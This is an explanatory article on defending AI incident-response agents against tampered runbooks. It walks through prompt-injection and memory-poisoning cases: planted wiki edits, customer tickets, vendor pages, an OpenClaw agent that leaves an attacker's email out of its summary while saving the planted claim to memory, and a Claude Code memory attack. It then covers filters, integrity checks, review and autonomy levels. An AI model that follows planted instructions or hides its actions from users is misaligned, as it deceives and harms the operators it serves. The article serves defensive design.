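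Many companies let any employee edit the operations wiki, so anyone with an ordinary employee login can plant instructions there. In *Your Agent Trusts That Wiki. Should It?*, Srivastava (2026) describes building an agent that could restart services and delete infrastructure. A security reviewer then asked what would happen if someone changed the wiki page the agent read. The wiki's history normally records the account, the time and the changed words, which helps an investigator afterwards, but the agent may act on the edit before anyone checks the history.

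**Compromised accounts.** An attacker with a stolen password or login session can do whatever the account's owner can do, and the edit history will show the owner's name instead of the attacker's. The runbook's usual maintainer is a good target because their edits attract the least attention. Login records may show an unfamiliar device or location, if the company still has them when it investigates.

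Customers can influence articles without an account inside the company if a support team turns resolved tickets into articles, by hand or with software that summarises them. For instance, a customer might report a false fix in a ticket. The ticket system keeps the customer's words, but the article lists an employee or the summarising software as its author. An investigator may never connect the article to the customer's ticket unless the article links to it.

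OWASP gives a similar example, in which a job applicant hides instructions in white text on a white background and a screening system later follows them. OWASP recommends text extraction that ignores formatting and detects hidden content, but this would not remove a false repair instruction written in visible text.

Some agents fetch a vendor's documentation during an incident. Anyone who can change the vendor's site, including an attacker who has broken into it, can change what the agent reads. Srivastava points out that external pages change all the time, so a change raises no alarm. The company's logs may contain only the address and time of the request, which are little help in finding out what the agent read if the vendor has since restored the page. OWASP recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. For external pages, those logs should include the retrieved text.

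An attacker who can get an agent to read a piece of text may also be able to get the agent to save it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) shows this in one run of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, using GPT-5.4. The user asked it to summarise four unread emails, one of which came from the attacker and posed as a routine note from the user. The agent summarised the other three, did not mention the fourth, and saved the attacker's statement in its permanent profile of the user. The chat showed only the summary. The session transcript recorded the agent saving the statement, so a company that keeps only its agents' chat messages would lose that evidence.

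A planted note can outlast the task that introduced it. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a Cisco researcher, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a software project and approved installing the packages it needed. Malicious content in the project then reached the agent's permanent memory and global settings, where it could influence later sessions in other projects. After Cisco reported this, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, which holds the agent's most trusted instructions.

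For an incident agent, the equivalent would be a saved note that replicas more than 6 minutes behind need rebuilding. The claim could come from an email, ticket or log message that the agent read while investigating. The agent would be the note's author, so an investigator would need the transcript to find out where the claim came from.

A company can also be wrong about who has write access. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44554* (2026) records a flaw in Open WebUI, a platform for running AI systems on a company's own machines. A user could name any document collection in a request, and the software would replace that collection with new content without checking whether the user had permission to change it. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw. Such an attack would leave no entry in the original wiki page's history, because it changes only the copy that the agent searches.

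### Why content filters miss planted instructions

A content filter reads a passage and blocks it if it looks malicious. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text that a model processes, and Zou and colleagues cite studies in which detectors caught them with few false alarms. An instruction stands out in an encyclopedia article because the article should contain only facts. But a runbook consists almost entirely of instructions, so a detector that looks for commands would either flag every runbook or let the planted command through with the legitimate ones.

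Srivastava gives the example of an instruction to "delete and recreate the affected stack" if memory pressure passes a threshold. A stack is a group of cloud resources that engineers create and delete together, and legitimate runbooks often call for this repair. The wording is the same whether the page's owner or an attacker wrote it, so a filter that checks the text has difficulty detecting the attack. A second filter on the agent's output has the same difficulty, because the company has authorised the agent to delete stacks.

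A changed threshold is harder still to catch. A runbook about replica lag will probably use the word "minutes" several times, so a changed unit does not stand out. Some filters detect strings of odd characters by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, but a runbook with one changed unit reads as smoothly as the original. Zou and colleagues found perplexity filters insufficient even against their planted passages, which opened with a repeated question.

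Another kind of filter checks whether a passage is true. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) presents a checker for retrieved text and states that some cases require knowledge of the world beyond the text. The checker could look up a public fact in other sources, but the right threshold for rebuilding one company's replica depends on the size of its database, how long a rebuild takes and how much load the other replicas can carry. Without those facts, the checker can't establish that a threshold of 6 minutes is wrong.

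Filters that inspect documents one by one can also overlook text within them. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes an ordinary document containing a passage that the model mistakes for a separate search result. The passage has no entry of its own in the index, so monitoring tools miss it and operators can't delete it directly.

### A test of filters and integrity checks

An integrity check tests whether a page is still the version the company approved, without judging its content. In a July 2026 article on DZone, a site for software developers, Srivastava compared this approach with content filtering in 100 scenarios. In 40 of them, someone had modified the instructions to introduce a harmful action. The sources were internal wikis, vendor documentation, other web content and mixtures of these.

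| Defence | Harmful changes caught | Legitimate runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| Content filtering | 14 of 40 | 2 of 60 |
| Integrity checks | 37 of 40 | 4 of 60 |

One author ran this test and published little of the method. The article doesn't name the model, reproduce the scenarios or explain how the two harmful changes were detected with no defence in place. Even if the 40 changes were a fair sample of real ones, catching 37 would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 80% to 98%. All the approaches did worst with mixed sources, but the article gives no figures for those cases.

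Srivastava says that the three misses involved changes to thresholds and conditions but no new types of action. An exact comparison of hashes would have caught those changes, which suggests that the test used something looser, perhaps a comparison of the actions or vocabulary on the page.

They could also have come from what the software did after the comparison. The article's sample code compares SHA-256 hashes, but when an internal page fails the comparison, it blocks only five listed actions, including deleting a stack and revoking credentials. Deleting a database replica isn't on the list, so software running this code would detect that the replica runbook no longer matched its approved hash and still let the agent delete the replica.

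However, Srivastava probably did not test the sample code. It refuses every action based on an external page, and half of the 60 legitimate runs used only external pages. Since 56 of the 60 were allowed in the test, Srivastava must have used different software or first copied the external pages into an approved internal store.

False alarms would matter more in daily use than in the test, because real attacks are much rarer than the test's 40 in 100. If one run in 1,000 used a tampered page, then at the rates in the table a content filter would raise about 95 false alarms for each attack it caught, and integrity checks would raise about 72. Filter alarms also take more work, because someone has to judge whether an instruction is right for the system, possibly in the middle of an outage. After an integrity alarm, an engineer can compare the page with its approved version and see the changed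 word immediately.

Srivastava doesn't explain why the integrity checks blocked four legitimate runs. One plausible cause is a correction that nobody had approved yet. If an engineer fixes the storage path at 10 a.m. and the replica fails at 11, a strict check will reject the corrected page. Falling back to the last approved version would keep the agent working but bring back the dead path. If a reviewer approved the planted line about 6 minutes, the check would also give no protection, because the text would match its hash and could carry a valid signature.

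## Human review and promotion to approved status

An integrity check is only as reliable as the approval behind it. Promotion moves a runbook version from draft into the set that agents may use, after stated checks. In software teams, colleagues already review code changes and automated tests run before the changes reach production. Runbooks need the same checks once an agent can act on them, but many companies let people edit runbooks without any.

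### From draft to withdrawal

Suppose the orders database team wants to make the replica runbook safer. In version 15, the agent would have to confirm that at least two other replicas are healthy before starting step 4. An engineer writes the change on a branch, which is a separate line of edits in the repository, and notes which incident prompted it. The indexing software doesn't read the branch, so agents keep retrieving version 14 in the meantime.

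Automated checks come next because they take little effort and save reviewers from looking for faults that software finds reliably. A script can confirm that the backup path exists, that every link works, and that the page lists an owner and an expiry date and contains no passwords. Anaconda, a company that distributes Python software, offers a scanner for agent skills that rates its findings from low to critical. An optional "deep scan" also uses an AI model to assess the skill's intent. Such scanners look for risky code and would probably miss a wrong database threshold, for the same reasons that other content filters would.

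Thresholds are better checked against the company's own measurements. Software can count how often the condition in step 4 was true over the past year. "Lag exceeds 6 hours" might have been true once, and "lag exceeds 6 minutes" 300 times. A reviewer who overlooked the changed word would notice that jump. The runbook should store the number and its unit in separate fields so that software can read the threshold.

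The service owner then judges whether the procedure is right for this database. For version 15, the owner asks whether two healthy replicas can carry the load at the busiest hour, and whether the proposed measurement shows that a replica is healthy.

Step 4 deletes a replica, so a second person should review it separately, perhaps someone from the team that runs the backups. Edits to other steps can make step 4 more dangerous. If somebody changes step 1 to read the lag from a source that reports seconds instead of minutes, the agent may misread the lag and start a rebuild far too early. The second review should therefore cover every edit that affects when or how a dangerous step runs.

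Running the commands on a spare replica tests whether they work, and a rehearsal can also test when the agent would choose them. The team gives the agent only the draft and a series of simulated alerts, with lags of 40 minutes, 5 hours and 7 hours, and records what it proposes. If the draft says "6 minutes" instead of "6 hours", the agent may propose a rebuild at 40 minutes, in which case the draft fails.

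Models can respond differently to the same alert, so each alert needs many runs. If the agent wrongly proposes a rebuild in 5% of runs, 10 runs will miss the fault about 60% of the time, and 60 runs will miss it about 5% of the time.

The approvers then approve one exact revision, which Git identifies by a hash. Any correction made because of the rehearsal changes the hash, so the corrected text needs a new approval. The record should state who approved which revision and which checks it passed, and the company can sign that record. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) present a package format for finished work, developed at their own company, that keeps the producer's and approver's signatures in separate files. They argue that a request for different conclusions should lead to new work, never to a silent rewrite of the signed version. They did not test whether software enforces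 this.

Releasing a runbook makes the approved text available to agents and removes version 14. Mistakes can enter at this step, after the last review. For its sample skills, AWS provides a command that packages the files for upload but leaves out evaluation files, readmes and changelogs, so the agent receives only some of the files in the repository. Whoever runs the command could also package an edited copy. Building the package automatically from the approved revision and recording its hash removes that opportunity.

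Any on-call engineer should be able to withdraw a runbook alone. A mistaken withdrawal wastes some time, whereas leaving a dangerous runbook in place could lead to the loss of a replica. The engineer should deactivate the runbook rather than delete it, as AWS suggests for skills because their deletion can't be undone. The engineer must also stop any investigation that has already loaded the runbook.

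Restoring an old version of a runbook should require approval again, since it may be out of date. In Dify, a platform for building AI applications, restoring an earlier version of a skill only replaces the current draft, which somebody must then publish.

### What a reviewer has to see

Comments in a Markdown file don't appear on the rendered page, but indexing software that reads the source file may keep them, so a model could receive an instruction that no reviewer saw. Reviewers therefore need the raw text as well as the rendered page, where a broken table or a misnumbered list is easier to spot. According to AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories*, the web app shows each of the agent's saved notes as rendered Markdown, so a reviewer could easily miss a comment.

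Raw text can also contain characters that a reviewer can't see or would misread. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width, characters that reverse the direction of the text around them, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. A comparison of two versions might mark a line as changed even though both look identical on screen. The review software should display such characters as visible codes. A stricter option is to reject every character outside a short permitted list, except in names that need them.

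The commands that cause damage are often in linked scripts. A step might be a single line that runs a rebuild script from another repository. If someone edits that script after approval, the runbook's effect changes even though its text and hash stay the same. The reviewer should read the script and any other scripts it calls, and the runbook should name the exact revision of each. The reviewer should also check each link's text against its address, since a link labelled "backup guide" can lead anywhere.

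The reviewer should also restate the conditions for each dangerous step in plain terms and consider edge cases. For example, some databases report no lag value once replication has stopped. Version 14 has no instruction for this case, and an agent might read the missing value as a very long lag. The reviewer could ask for an explicit instruction to stop and call an engineer.

A line-by-line comparison is the best way to find a changed word, but a new line that is safe on its own can be dangerous when combined with an old one. The reviewer also needs to read the whole new version of the procedure once, as an agent would receive it.

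### Repository rules and the SLSA source track

Repository software can enforce much of this process. A file in the repository lists who must approve changes to each document, so the software blocks an edit to the replica runbook until someone from the database team has approved it. Another rule prevents authors from approving their own changes. The software can also cancel approvals whenever someone edits the proposal again. Without that rule, an attacker could wait for colleagues to approve a harmless edit and then change "hours" to "minutes" before it takes effect.

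Anyone who can edit the list of owners can add an account to it, and an administrator can usually switch the review rules off. Changes to the list or the rules should therefore also need a second person's approval.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework for grading how well an organisation protects the process that produces its software. It dropped its requirements for source files in version 1.0 to focus on the build process, and later restored them as a separate "source track". SLSA's *Source* defines the track's four levels.

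| Level | Main requirement | Effect on the replica runbook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the files in a version control system | Every version has a fixed identifier |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record how each revision came about | Nobody can quietly erase the edit that changed "hours" |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules continuously, with evidence | Other software can confirm which rules applied to version 14 |
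| 4 | Have two trusted people review every change to a protected branch | One stolen account can't change the runbook alone |

At level 4, the two people may be the author and one reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree on the final revision, so any change made during the review must be reviewed too. Each approval applies to one place, such as a particular branch of a repository. If the payments team copies the approved version 14 into its own repository, the copy needs a new review.

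When an engineer asks an AI agent to draft an edit and open the change request, the repository lists the agent as the author. The engineer can then approve the edit despite a rule against self-approval, even though no other person was involved. SLSA requires two trusted persons and defines a trusted person as a human, so an edit uploaded by an agent needs two human reviewers.

An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from this requirement, such as a program that moves code between repositories, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An incident agent's code might meet this condition, but its output depends on tickets and log messages that outsiders can write. If the agent were exempt, it could turn a customer's ticket into an approved runbook without human review.

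SLSA also lets organisations add their own properties to the record for each revision. A company could define one for "rehearsed on a spare replica" and have its indexing software reject any revision without it.

Level 4 makes it harder for one person, or one stolen account, to plant an edit. But even level 4 doesn't require either reviewer to understand databases, so two careful people can still approve the same mistake.

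### How many harmful edits two reviewers miss

The value of a second reviewer depends largely on whether that person reads the edit independently. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of harmful edits, an invented figure. One reviewer misses 30%. Two reviewers who work independently miss

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

Now suppose that half the time the second reviewer sees the first approval and simply trusts it. An edit that the first reviewer missed then gets past the second with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Together they miss

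0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%,

more than twice as many. If the second reviewer always trusts the first, they miss 30%, the same as one reviewer alone. Review software can reduce this problem by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has submitted one.

Giving reviewers better information can help as much as making them independent. Suppose that showing them the raw text, visible codes for hidden characters and a count of past triggers raises each reviewer's catch rate to 85%. If the second reviewer still relies on the first reviewer's judgment half the time, together they miss 0.15 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15), or about 8.6%, which is slightly less than two fully independent reviewers would miss without that information.

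Reviewers can also share a blind spot. Suppose 10% of harmful edits are in hidden comments and both reviewers read only the rendered page. They miss all of those and 9% of the others, or 18.1% of all harmful edits. Adding a third independent reviewer of the rendered page would reduce this to 12.4%. A script that rejects comments would reduce it to 8.1% with two reviewers, and would take far less work.

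### An AWS team's trial of agent-proposed edits

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week trial at AWS with a team that ran an online data reporting service. The team's eight engineers took weekly turns on call and kept their runbooks as Markdown files in a Git repository.

Throughout the trial, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, responded to each new ticket. It searched the runbooks, looked at logs where useful and posted an assessment as a comment, usually within about a minute. In the second phase, another agent read each ticket after the engineers had resolved it. It compared the first agent's assessment with what the engineers had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbooks, and suggested edits. Engineers could turn the suggestions into change requests, which went through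 peer review.

The paper gives its results week by week. Adding up those figures produces the following totals and averages:

| Measure | Phase one (8 weeks) | Phase two (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Change requests for the documents | 28 | 21 |
| Change requests per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Words in the documents, first to last week | 61,392 to 75,662 | 75,892 to 81,858 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |
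| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |

The paper's abstract refers to 232 incidents, but the weekly tables count tickets, and D'Antonio and Xie note that one incident can result in several. Their text also gives 28 change requests for the whole trial, which matches the figure for phase one alone, while the weekly figures add up to 49.

The documents grew by 23% in phase one, before the edit-suggesting agent was running, and by 8% in phase two. Change requests per ticket fell by more than half once the agent started making suggestions. This doesn't show that the agent discouraged editing, because the number of tickets doubled and the team may already have filled the most obvious gaps.

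Workload explains only part of the decline. In weeks 6 and 7 of phase two, the busiest pair, 48 tickets led to only two change requests. But weeks 2 and 8 were quiet, with 11 and 12 tickets, and produced one change request between them. The team expected its engineers to update runbooks but didn't enforce this. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that an agent's suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updates.

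In phase one, the average resolution time for alarm tickets rose from 2.7 days in week 1 to 12.9 in week 3, then fell to 0.7 by week 8. In phase two, it rose from 1.0 day in week 6 to 8.8 in week 7. The average for both kinds of ticket was higher in phase two than in phase one. D'Antonio and Xie describe a downward trend and say that the team resolved incidents faster, which fits weeks 3 to 8 of phase one, but week 3 was unusually bad. They acknowledge that many outside factors affect resolution times and say they would have preferred to measure the time to diagnosis.

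The trial had no comparison team working without the agents, and the paper gives no figures from before the first agent started. The paper therefore can't show whether the agents made repairs faster or slower, or improved the runbooks. It does show that a team of eight could run this process on a live service, with about three change requests a week to review.

It also shows that review can catch an agent's mistake. The agent suggested checking a log file that didn't exist for that service, apparently because it had generalised from another service's runbook, and a reviewer discarded the suggestion. D'Antonio and Xie say that engineers accepted most suggestions and that review kept all incorrect information out of the documents. They don't report how many suggestions the agent made, and nobody checked the approved edits afterwards for missed errors, so there is no measured figure here to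 compare with the 70% in the calculation above.

### Measuring reviewer fatigue

D'Antonio and Xie warn that people may start to ignore change requests if too many arrive. They counted the requests but did not measure how carefully anyone read them, so this warning is a judgement from experience. They propose that the agent combine minor fixes into one weekly request per runbook. This reduces interruptions, but a harmful word is easier to miss among 20 harmless corrections, so changes to dangerous steps should stay in separate requests.

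A company can measure reviewer fatigue by adding known harmful edits to the review queue, with the software set to block their release, and comparing the share that reviewers catch in quiet and busy weeks. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted edits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so a test this small would reveal only a large decline.

Repository records can provide an earlier warning of careless review. If a reviewer approves a 60-line edit 20 seconds after opening it, they probably haven't read it. A rising share of approvals without a question or correction could mean that authors are getting better or that reviewers are paying less attention. Testing reviewers with deliberately flawed edits can help distinguish the two.

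### Edits made during an incident

An engineer may discover during an outage that version 14 of the runbook is wrong. Suppose the backups have moved again, the lag has passed 6 hours, and the agent is about to run step 4. One engineer should be able to stop the agent and withdraw the step immediately, but correcting the text can wait a few minutes for a second person.

That second person could be the engineer leading the response, or another on-call engineer who didn't write the edit. They should be able to approve only edits that make the runbook more cautious and corrections, such as a new path, that somebody has just confirmed on the live system. The database owner should still have to approve lowering the threshold for deleting a replica, even if the company has to wake them. Otherwise an attacker could present "6 minutes" as an urgent correction when everyone is tired and in a hurry.

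An emergency version should apply only to the named incident and expire when the incident closes or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. The software should then keep steps 1 to 3 available and block step 4 until the owner promotes a corrected version. It shouldn't return to version 14, because the team now knows that its path is wrong. The owner can promote the correction on the next working day, and should also check what agents did while the emergency version was active.

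If a team switches off the review rule, even for ten minutes, any revision that reaches the branch in that time interrupts the record of continuous enforcement under SLSA's requirements. The record must then start again from a later revision. If all the runbooks are on one branch, this affects the evidence for all of them. Teams can avoid the interruption by keeping emergency text in a separate store and labelling it clearly for the agent.

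The number of emergency edits is also worth tracking, because a team that needs one every week probably has an approval process that is too slow or runbooks that are badly out of date.

### What products require before an agent uses new text

AWS's incident agent stores procedures as skills, and facts about the customer's systems and past incidents as memories. According to AWS's April 2026 guide to skills, a new skill is active by default, and a user who edits one in the web app clicks "Save" to apply the changes. The guide doesn't mention approval by a second person. AWS automatically converted customers' existing runbooks into skills and left customers to check the results.

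Memories have even fewer barriers, and AWS's guide to them describes no approval step before the agent uses a new one. A user can tell the agent in chat to remember something, such as AWS's example that an alarm is "flaky during deployments", and the agent writes it directly to the store. If someone saved such a note about the replica lag alarm by mistake, the agent might dismiss a real failure. A separate learning agent runs once a day after recent investigations and saves the causes it finds. AWS keeps every version of a memory and lets users restore or deactivate it, which helps after someone notices a problem.

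The separation between facts and procedures is also not strictly kept in practice. *I tried creating a custom memory store with DevOps Agent* (Takayama, 2026) quotes an example from AWS's documentation in which a user asks the agent to create a memory store for "standard runbooks". Takayama also had the agent examine four alarms and save a memory for each, including what to check first and how. These memories are short, agent-written runbooks that the agent could use in its next investigation.

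A company can build a stricter process around the product. Since August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, customers have been able to define skills and memories in files and deploy them through an automated pipeline. The company can keep those files in a repository that requires two reviewers. It would also have to restrict editing through the web app and chat so that people can't bypass the repository. Access profiles, which AWS's *Document history* lists under November 2026, may help with this because they assign roles to users and groups. That page now calls the product AWS Ops Agent. The "Reviews" feature that AWS introduced in October assesses completed investigations and doesn't approve runbooks.

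Practice varies widely among other products. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent asks a person to approve infrastructure changes by default, but makes its own "session insights" searchable without requiring review. In Dify, an imported skill arrives as a draft for someone to review and publish. By contrast, agents in Lens, a tool for managing clusters of servers, write their own memories. They can also learn from Slack channel messages that aren't addressed to them, so anyone who can post in the channel can influence what they remember.

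Write permissions are a simple way to separate approved runbooks from an agent's notes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that have read-only access to an organisation-wide store but can write to stores for individual users. A company could keep its approved runbooks in the read-only store and let the agent save notes elsewhere. To become a runbook, a note would have to go through the same promotion process as any other draft.

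Drafts from an agent need extra evidence. D'Antonio and Xie recommend that an agent not read its own feedback directly, because it can convince itself of a wrong answer. A reviewer should therefore receive the original ticket, the commands that ran and their output along with the agent's summary. The reviewer also has to ask whether the repair caused the recovery. For example, if a large batch job slowed a replica and finished two minutes after the agent restarted replication, the replica would have caught up anyway. An agent that saved the restart as the solution would have recorded a step that didn't fix the problem, and a rehearsal on a healthy spare replica would not reveal the mistake.

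## Risk ratings and the approval each step needs

Even after a human approves the text of the replica runbook, each step needs its own risk rating, a label that sets how much human approval an agent needs to run it. Step 1 reads the replica's lag, while step 4 deletes the replica, which is a copy of the database. If the whole runbook had a single rating, a high one would mean waking an engineer to let the agent read the lag, and a low one would let the agent delete the replica by itself.

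At least one published standard nevertheless rates the whole document. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (November 2023), from the standards body OASIS, defines a file format for procedures that respond to cyberattacks. Each playbook can have three numbers from 0 to 100. Impact is the effect that running the playbook might have on the organisation, severity is the seriousness of the problem it addresses, and priority ranks it against other playbooks, with 1 as the highest. An example playbook that searches for malware has a severity of 70 and an impact of 5, because malware is serious but looking for it does little harm. An approval rule should therefore use impact and ignore severity.

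The playbook's producer judges impact subjectively, so a 40 from one company may not match a 40 from another. A value of 0 can mean either undefined or benign, and software that always treated 0 as benign would let an unrated playbook run freely.

The properties that all CACAO steps share include an owner and a time limit, but not an impact rating. A company could add a rating to each step through the format's extensions. It could also set a delay before a step starts, for example to give people ten minutes to cancel a deletion.

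### Four factors

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had to repair a lagging replica much like the one in the invented runbook. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy load had put the replica so far behind that replication failed. The repair was to delete the replica's data and copy everything again from the primary. The copying tool hung without explanation, so an engineer tried to clear the replica's directory again but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

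GitLab's regular backups had been failing unnoticed, so it restored the database from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken six hours earlier for a test. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost the database changes made since the snapshot.

Four factors explain why that command was so dangerous, and they can serve to rate any step:

- **Reversibility** is whether the company can restore the earlier state, how long that takes and what it loses. It depends on a working backup, which GitLab only believed it had.
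- **Reach** is the number of users and systems the step could affect, including when it goes wrong. GitLab's replica was a standby, so deleting its data should have affected no users, but the mistake affected everyone on the site.
- **Privilege** is the permission the step requires. An account that can delete data on any database server can do far more damage than this repair needs.
- **Time to stop** is how long people have between the start of the step and serious damage. At GitLab, the engineer reacted almost as soon as the mistake became clear, and that was already too late.

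A step's worst factor should decide its rating. If a team scores each factor from 1 (safest) to 4 (riskiest), a step that deletes old backups might score 4 for reversibility, 1 for reach because no user notices a missing backup, and 2 for each of the others. The average of 2.25 would make the deletion look fairly safe.

For the replica runbook, the ratings might be as follows:

| Step | Reversibility | Reach | Privilege | Time to stop | Rating and approval |
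|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the lag | Nothing to reverse | None | Read measurements | Not needed | Low: no approval |
| 2. Restart replication | Reversible within minutes | One replica | Restart one service | Minutes | Moderate: approved in advance, one replica at a time; the agent notifies the on-call engineer |
| 3. Fail over | Reversible, but applications may lose connections | All applications using the replica, and the replica that takes over | Redirect traffic | About a minute | High: the on-call engineer approves |
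| 4. Rebuild | Irreversible | The replica, and the others that carry its load | Delete a database copy | Seconds | Critical: the on-call engineer and a member of the database team approve |

Step 4 is critical because it deletes the old replica before restoring the new one. The team could reverse that order, building a new replica on a spare machine and deleting the old one only after the new one has caught up. If the agent then retrieved version 11 with its dead storage path, the restore would fail, but the company would still have its slow replica. The deletion would remain critical, but the restore could have a lower rating, and nobody would have to approve a deletion in the middle of the night. The team would need a spare machine with enough storage.

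*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility and impact, and warns that coarse classes block safe actions while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. It recommends that software first reject forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. For the replica runbook, deleting the primary belongs on the forbidden list, which no approval can override.

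### Changes approved in advance

Companies approved routine changes in advance long before they had AI agents. Continuous Delivery (2010), a website on software releases, explains the three kinds of change in ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. For a normal change, somebody files a request and others assess and authorise it. A standard change is low-risk and already authorised. Emergency changes have a separate process.

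According to Metro State's *Change Management*, a university guide, a standard change has a defined trigger, well-known and proven tasks, authority given in advance, and usually a low risk. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2024), the documentation for a widely used change management product, also requires a documented procedure with a track record.

Restarting replication meets these conditions. A lag alert triggers it, engineers do it often, and it rarely causes harm. A rebuild is too risky to meet them, and it probably lacks the track record too, since the team may do it only once a year.

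A standard change traditionally relied on a person to recognise the trigger. When an agent takes over, software should confirm the trigger by reading the lag directly from the monitoring system, because the agent may have misread it. The advance approval should also lapse when someone edits the restart command or the company upgrades the database, since the track record applies only to the old command and database version used together.

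Asking for approval every time also has drawbacks. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter from Google's book on reliability engineering, argues that when a failover is well defined, it makes no sense for a person to keep pressing a button to let the system continue. The chapter concedes that automatic procedures sometimes make things worse, and recommends limiting them to well-defined cases.

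### Google's autonomy levels

Google's engineers published a detailed account of such limits for AI agents in 2026. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, define five levels according to which tasks a person still does. Software handles monitoring at every level in their table, and the other tasks divide as follows:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Directs a repair with several steps |
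|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

If a replica were lagging, an L1 agent would recommend restarting replication and the engineer would type the command. An L2 agent would prepare the restart and wait for approval. An L3 agent would restart replication and notify the engineer. An L4 agent would also detect that the restart hadn't helped, fail over, and decide for itself whether to rebuild.

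Google's incident agent, AI Operator, needs a person's approval for critical operations (L2) but handles minor incidents alone (L3). The level therefore depends on the situation as well as the agent. For example, the same agent could restart replication alone at L3 but need approval to rebuild a replica at L2.

An agent starts at L2 and moves up for a specific scenario after it succeeds on enough past incidents for which human experts have verified the correct repair. Google scores a repair as correct only if it exactly matches the verified one, including details such as the software version, so a vague suggestion to roll back doesn't count.

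A track record can hardly justify letting an agent take rare steps without approval. To show with 95% confidence that an agent chooses wrongly in fewer than 1% of cases, a team needs about 300 consecutive cases without an error, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. A company with 300 lag alerts a year could collect that evidence for restarts within a year. If it does only one rebuild a year, it would need simulations to collect enough evidence for rebuilds.

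Google's published results don't show how safe autonomous repair is. In an A/B test, a tool that suggests likely causes cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that an AI system assembles for each incident cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. These are Google's own figures, and both tools help a person who decides what to do. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no rate of wrong or harmful repairs at L3.

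### Checking the risk when the step runs

Reviewers assign the runbook's risk ratings on an ordinary working day, but the risk can be quite different when the agent is about to act. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means removing one group of servers from the load balancer so that the others receive its traffic. Draining a cell may be safe under normal conditions and dangerous during a regional peak.

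Some invented numbers show why. If a service has n equal cells running at a fraction u of their capacity and engineers drain k of them, the load on each remaining cell becomes

un / (n − k).

With ten cells at 60% load, draining one raises the others to 67%. At 92% load, the same command would push them to 102%, and the service would start to fail in cells that had been healthy.

Google's agents can't drain a cell directly. They send a request to an action gateway called the Actuation Agent, or Actus, which is software outside the model that checks each proposed action before it reaches production. Actus turns the request into an exact plan, confirms that the plan concerns an open incident, and checks for other actions in progress. The risk assessment covers current deployments, other incidents, the time of day and how much failure the service's reliability target still allows.

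If an agent asks to act alone at L3 and the gateway finds a high risk score or an abnormal state in production, the gateway downgrades the request to L2 and asks an engineer. For example, the agent might drain a cell by itself on a quiet day but have to wait for a person at peak load.

Google also requires every tool that agents use to support a dry run, which predicts the outcome of an action without changing anything. For step 4, a dry run could show the machine and how much data the command would delete, and try to open the backup. It would catch the dead path in version 11 if it tries to open the backup instead of just printing the path. Like a rehearsal, it would miss a planted threshold of 6 minutes.

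The live assessment should only be able to make a step's approval requirement stricter. If the fixed rating requires two approvers, the step should still need two when conditions are calm. The fixed rating also limits the damage from bad data in the live assessment.

Missing data should count as high risk, since an outage can disable the tools that measure it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how AWS couldn't update its public status page for two hours when its storage service S3 failed in February 2017. The page's administration tool depended on S3. During such an outage, a gateway that read "no alarms" from a broken monitoring system would approve high-risk actions as if they were low-risk.

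A large outage raises the risk of almost every action, so automatic downgrades may take autonomy from many agents at once and send their approval requests to the few engineers who are already busiest. Google gives engineers a "Red Button" that pauses all agent actions in progress, blocks new ones or withdraws L3 permission everywhere. A company should also hold back less urgent requests, so that a proposed rebuild doesn't wait behind 30 proposed restarts.

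### How ratings go wrong

Runbook authors have a reason to rate their steps too low. An engineer who has waited 20 minutes for approvals during an outage may write "moderate" next to the failover to avoid waiting again. Attaching a minimum rating to each tool removes much of this temptation. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes tool definitions that include each tool's potential impact, for example safe, reversible or destructive. If the tool that deletes replicas has a minimum rating of critical, an author can't give a step that uses it a lower rating. An author who wants fewer approvals has to make the step safer, as with the rebuild on a spare machine.

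Past incidents can correct risk ratings that people made in good faith but got wrong. *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser's companion post to Google's paper, describes a system that tags each past incident with risk categories, which agents can consult before applying a repair. If restarting replication once interrupted a recovery, the next agent would find that out before restarting it again.

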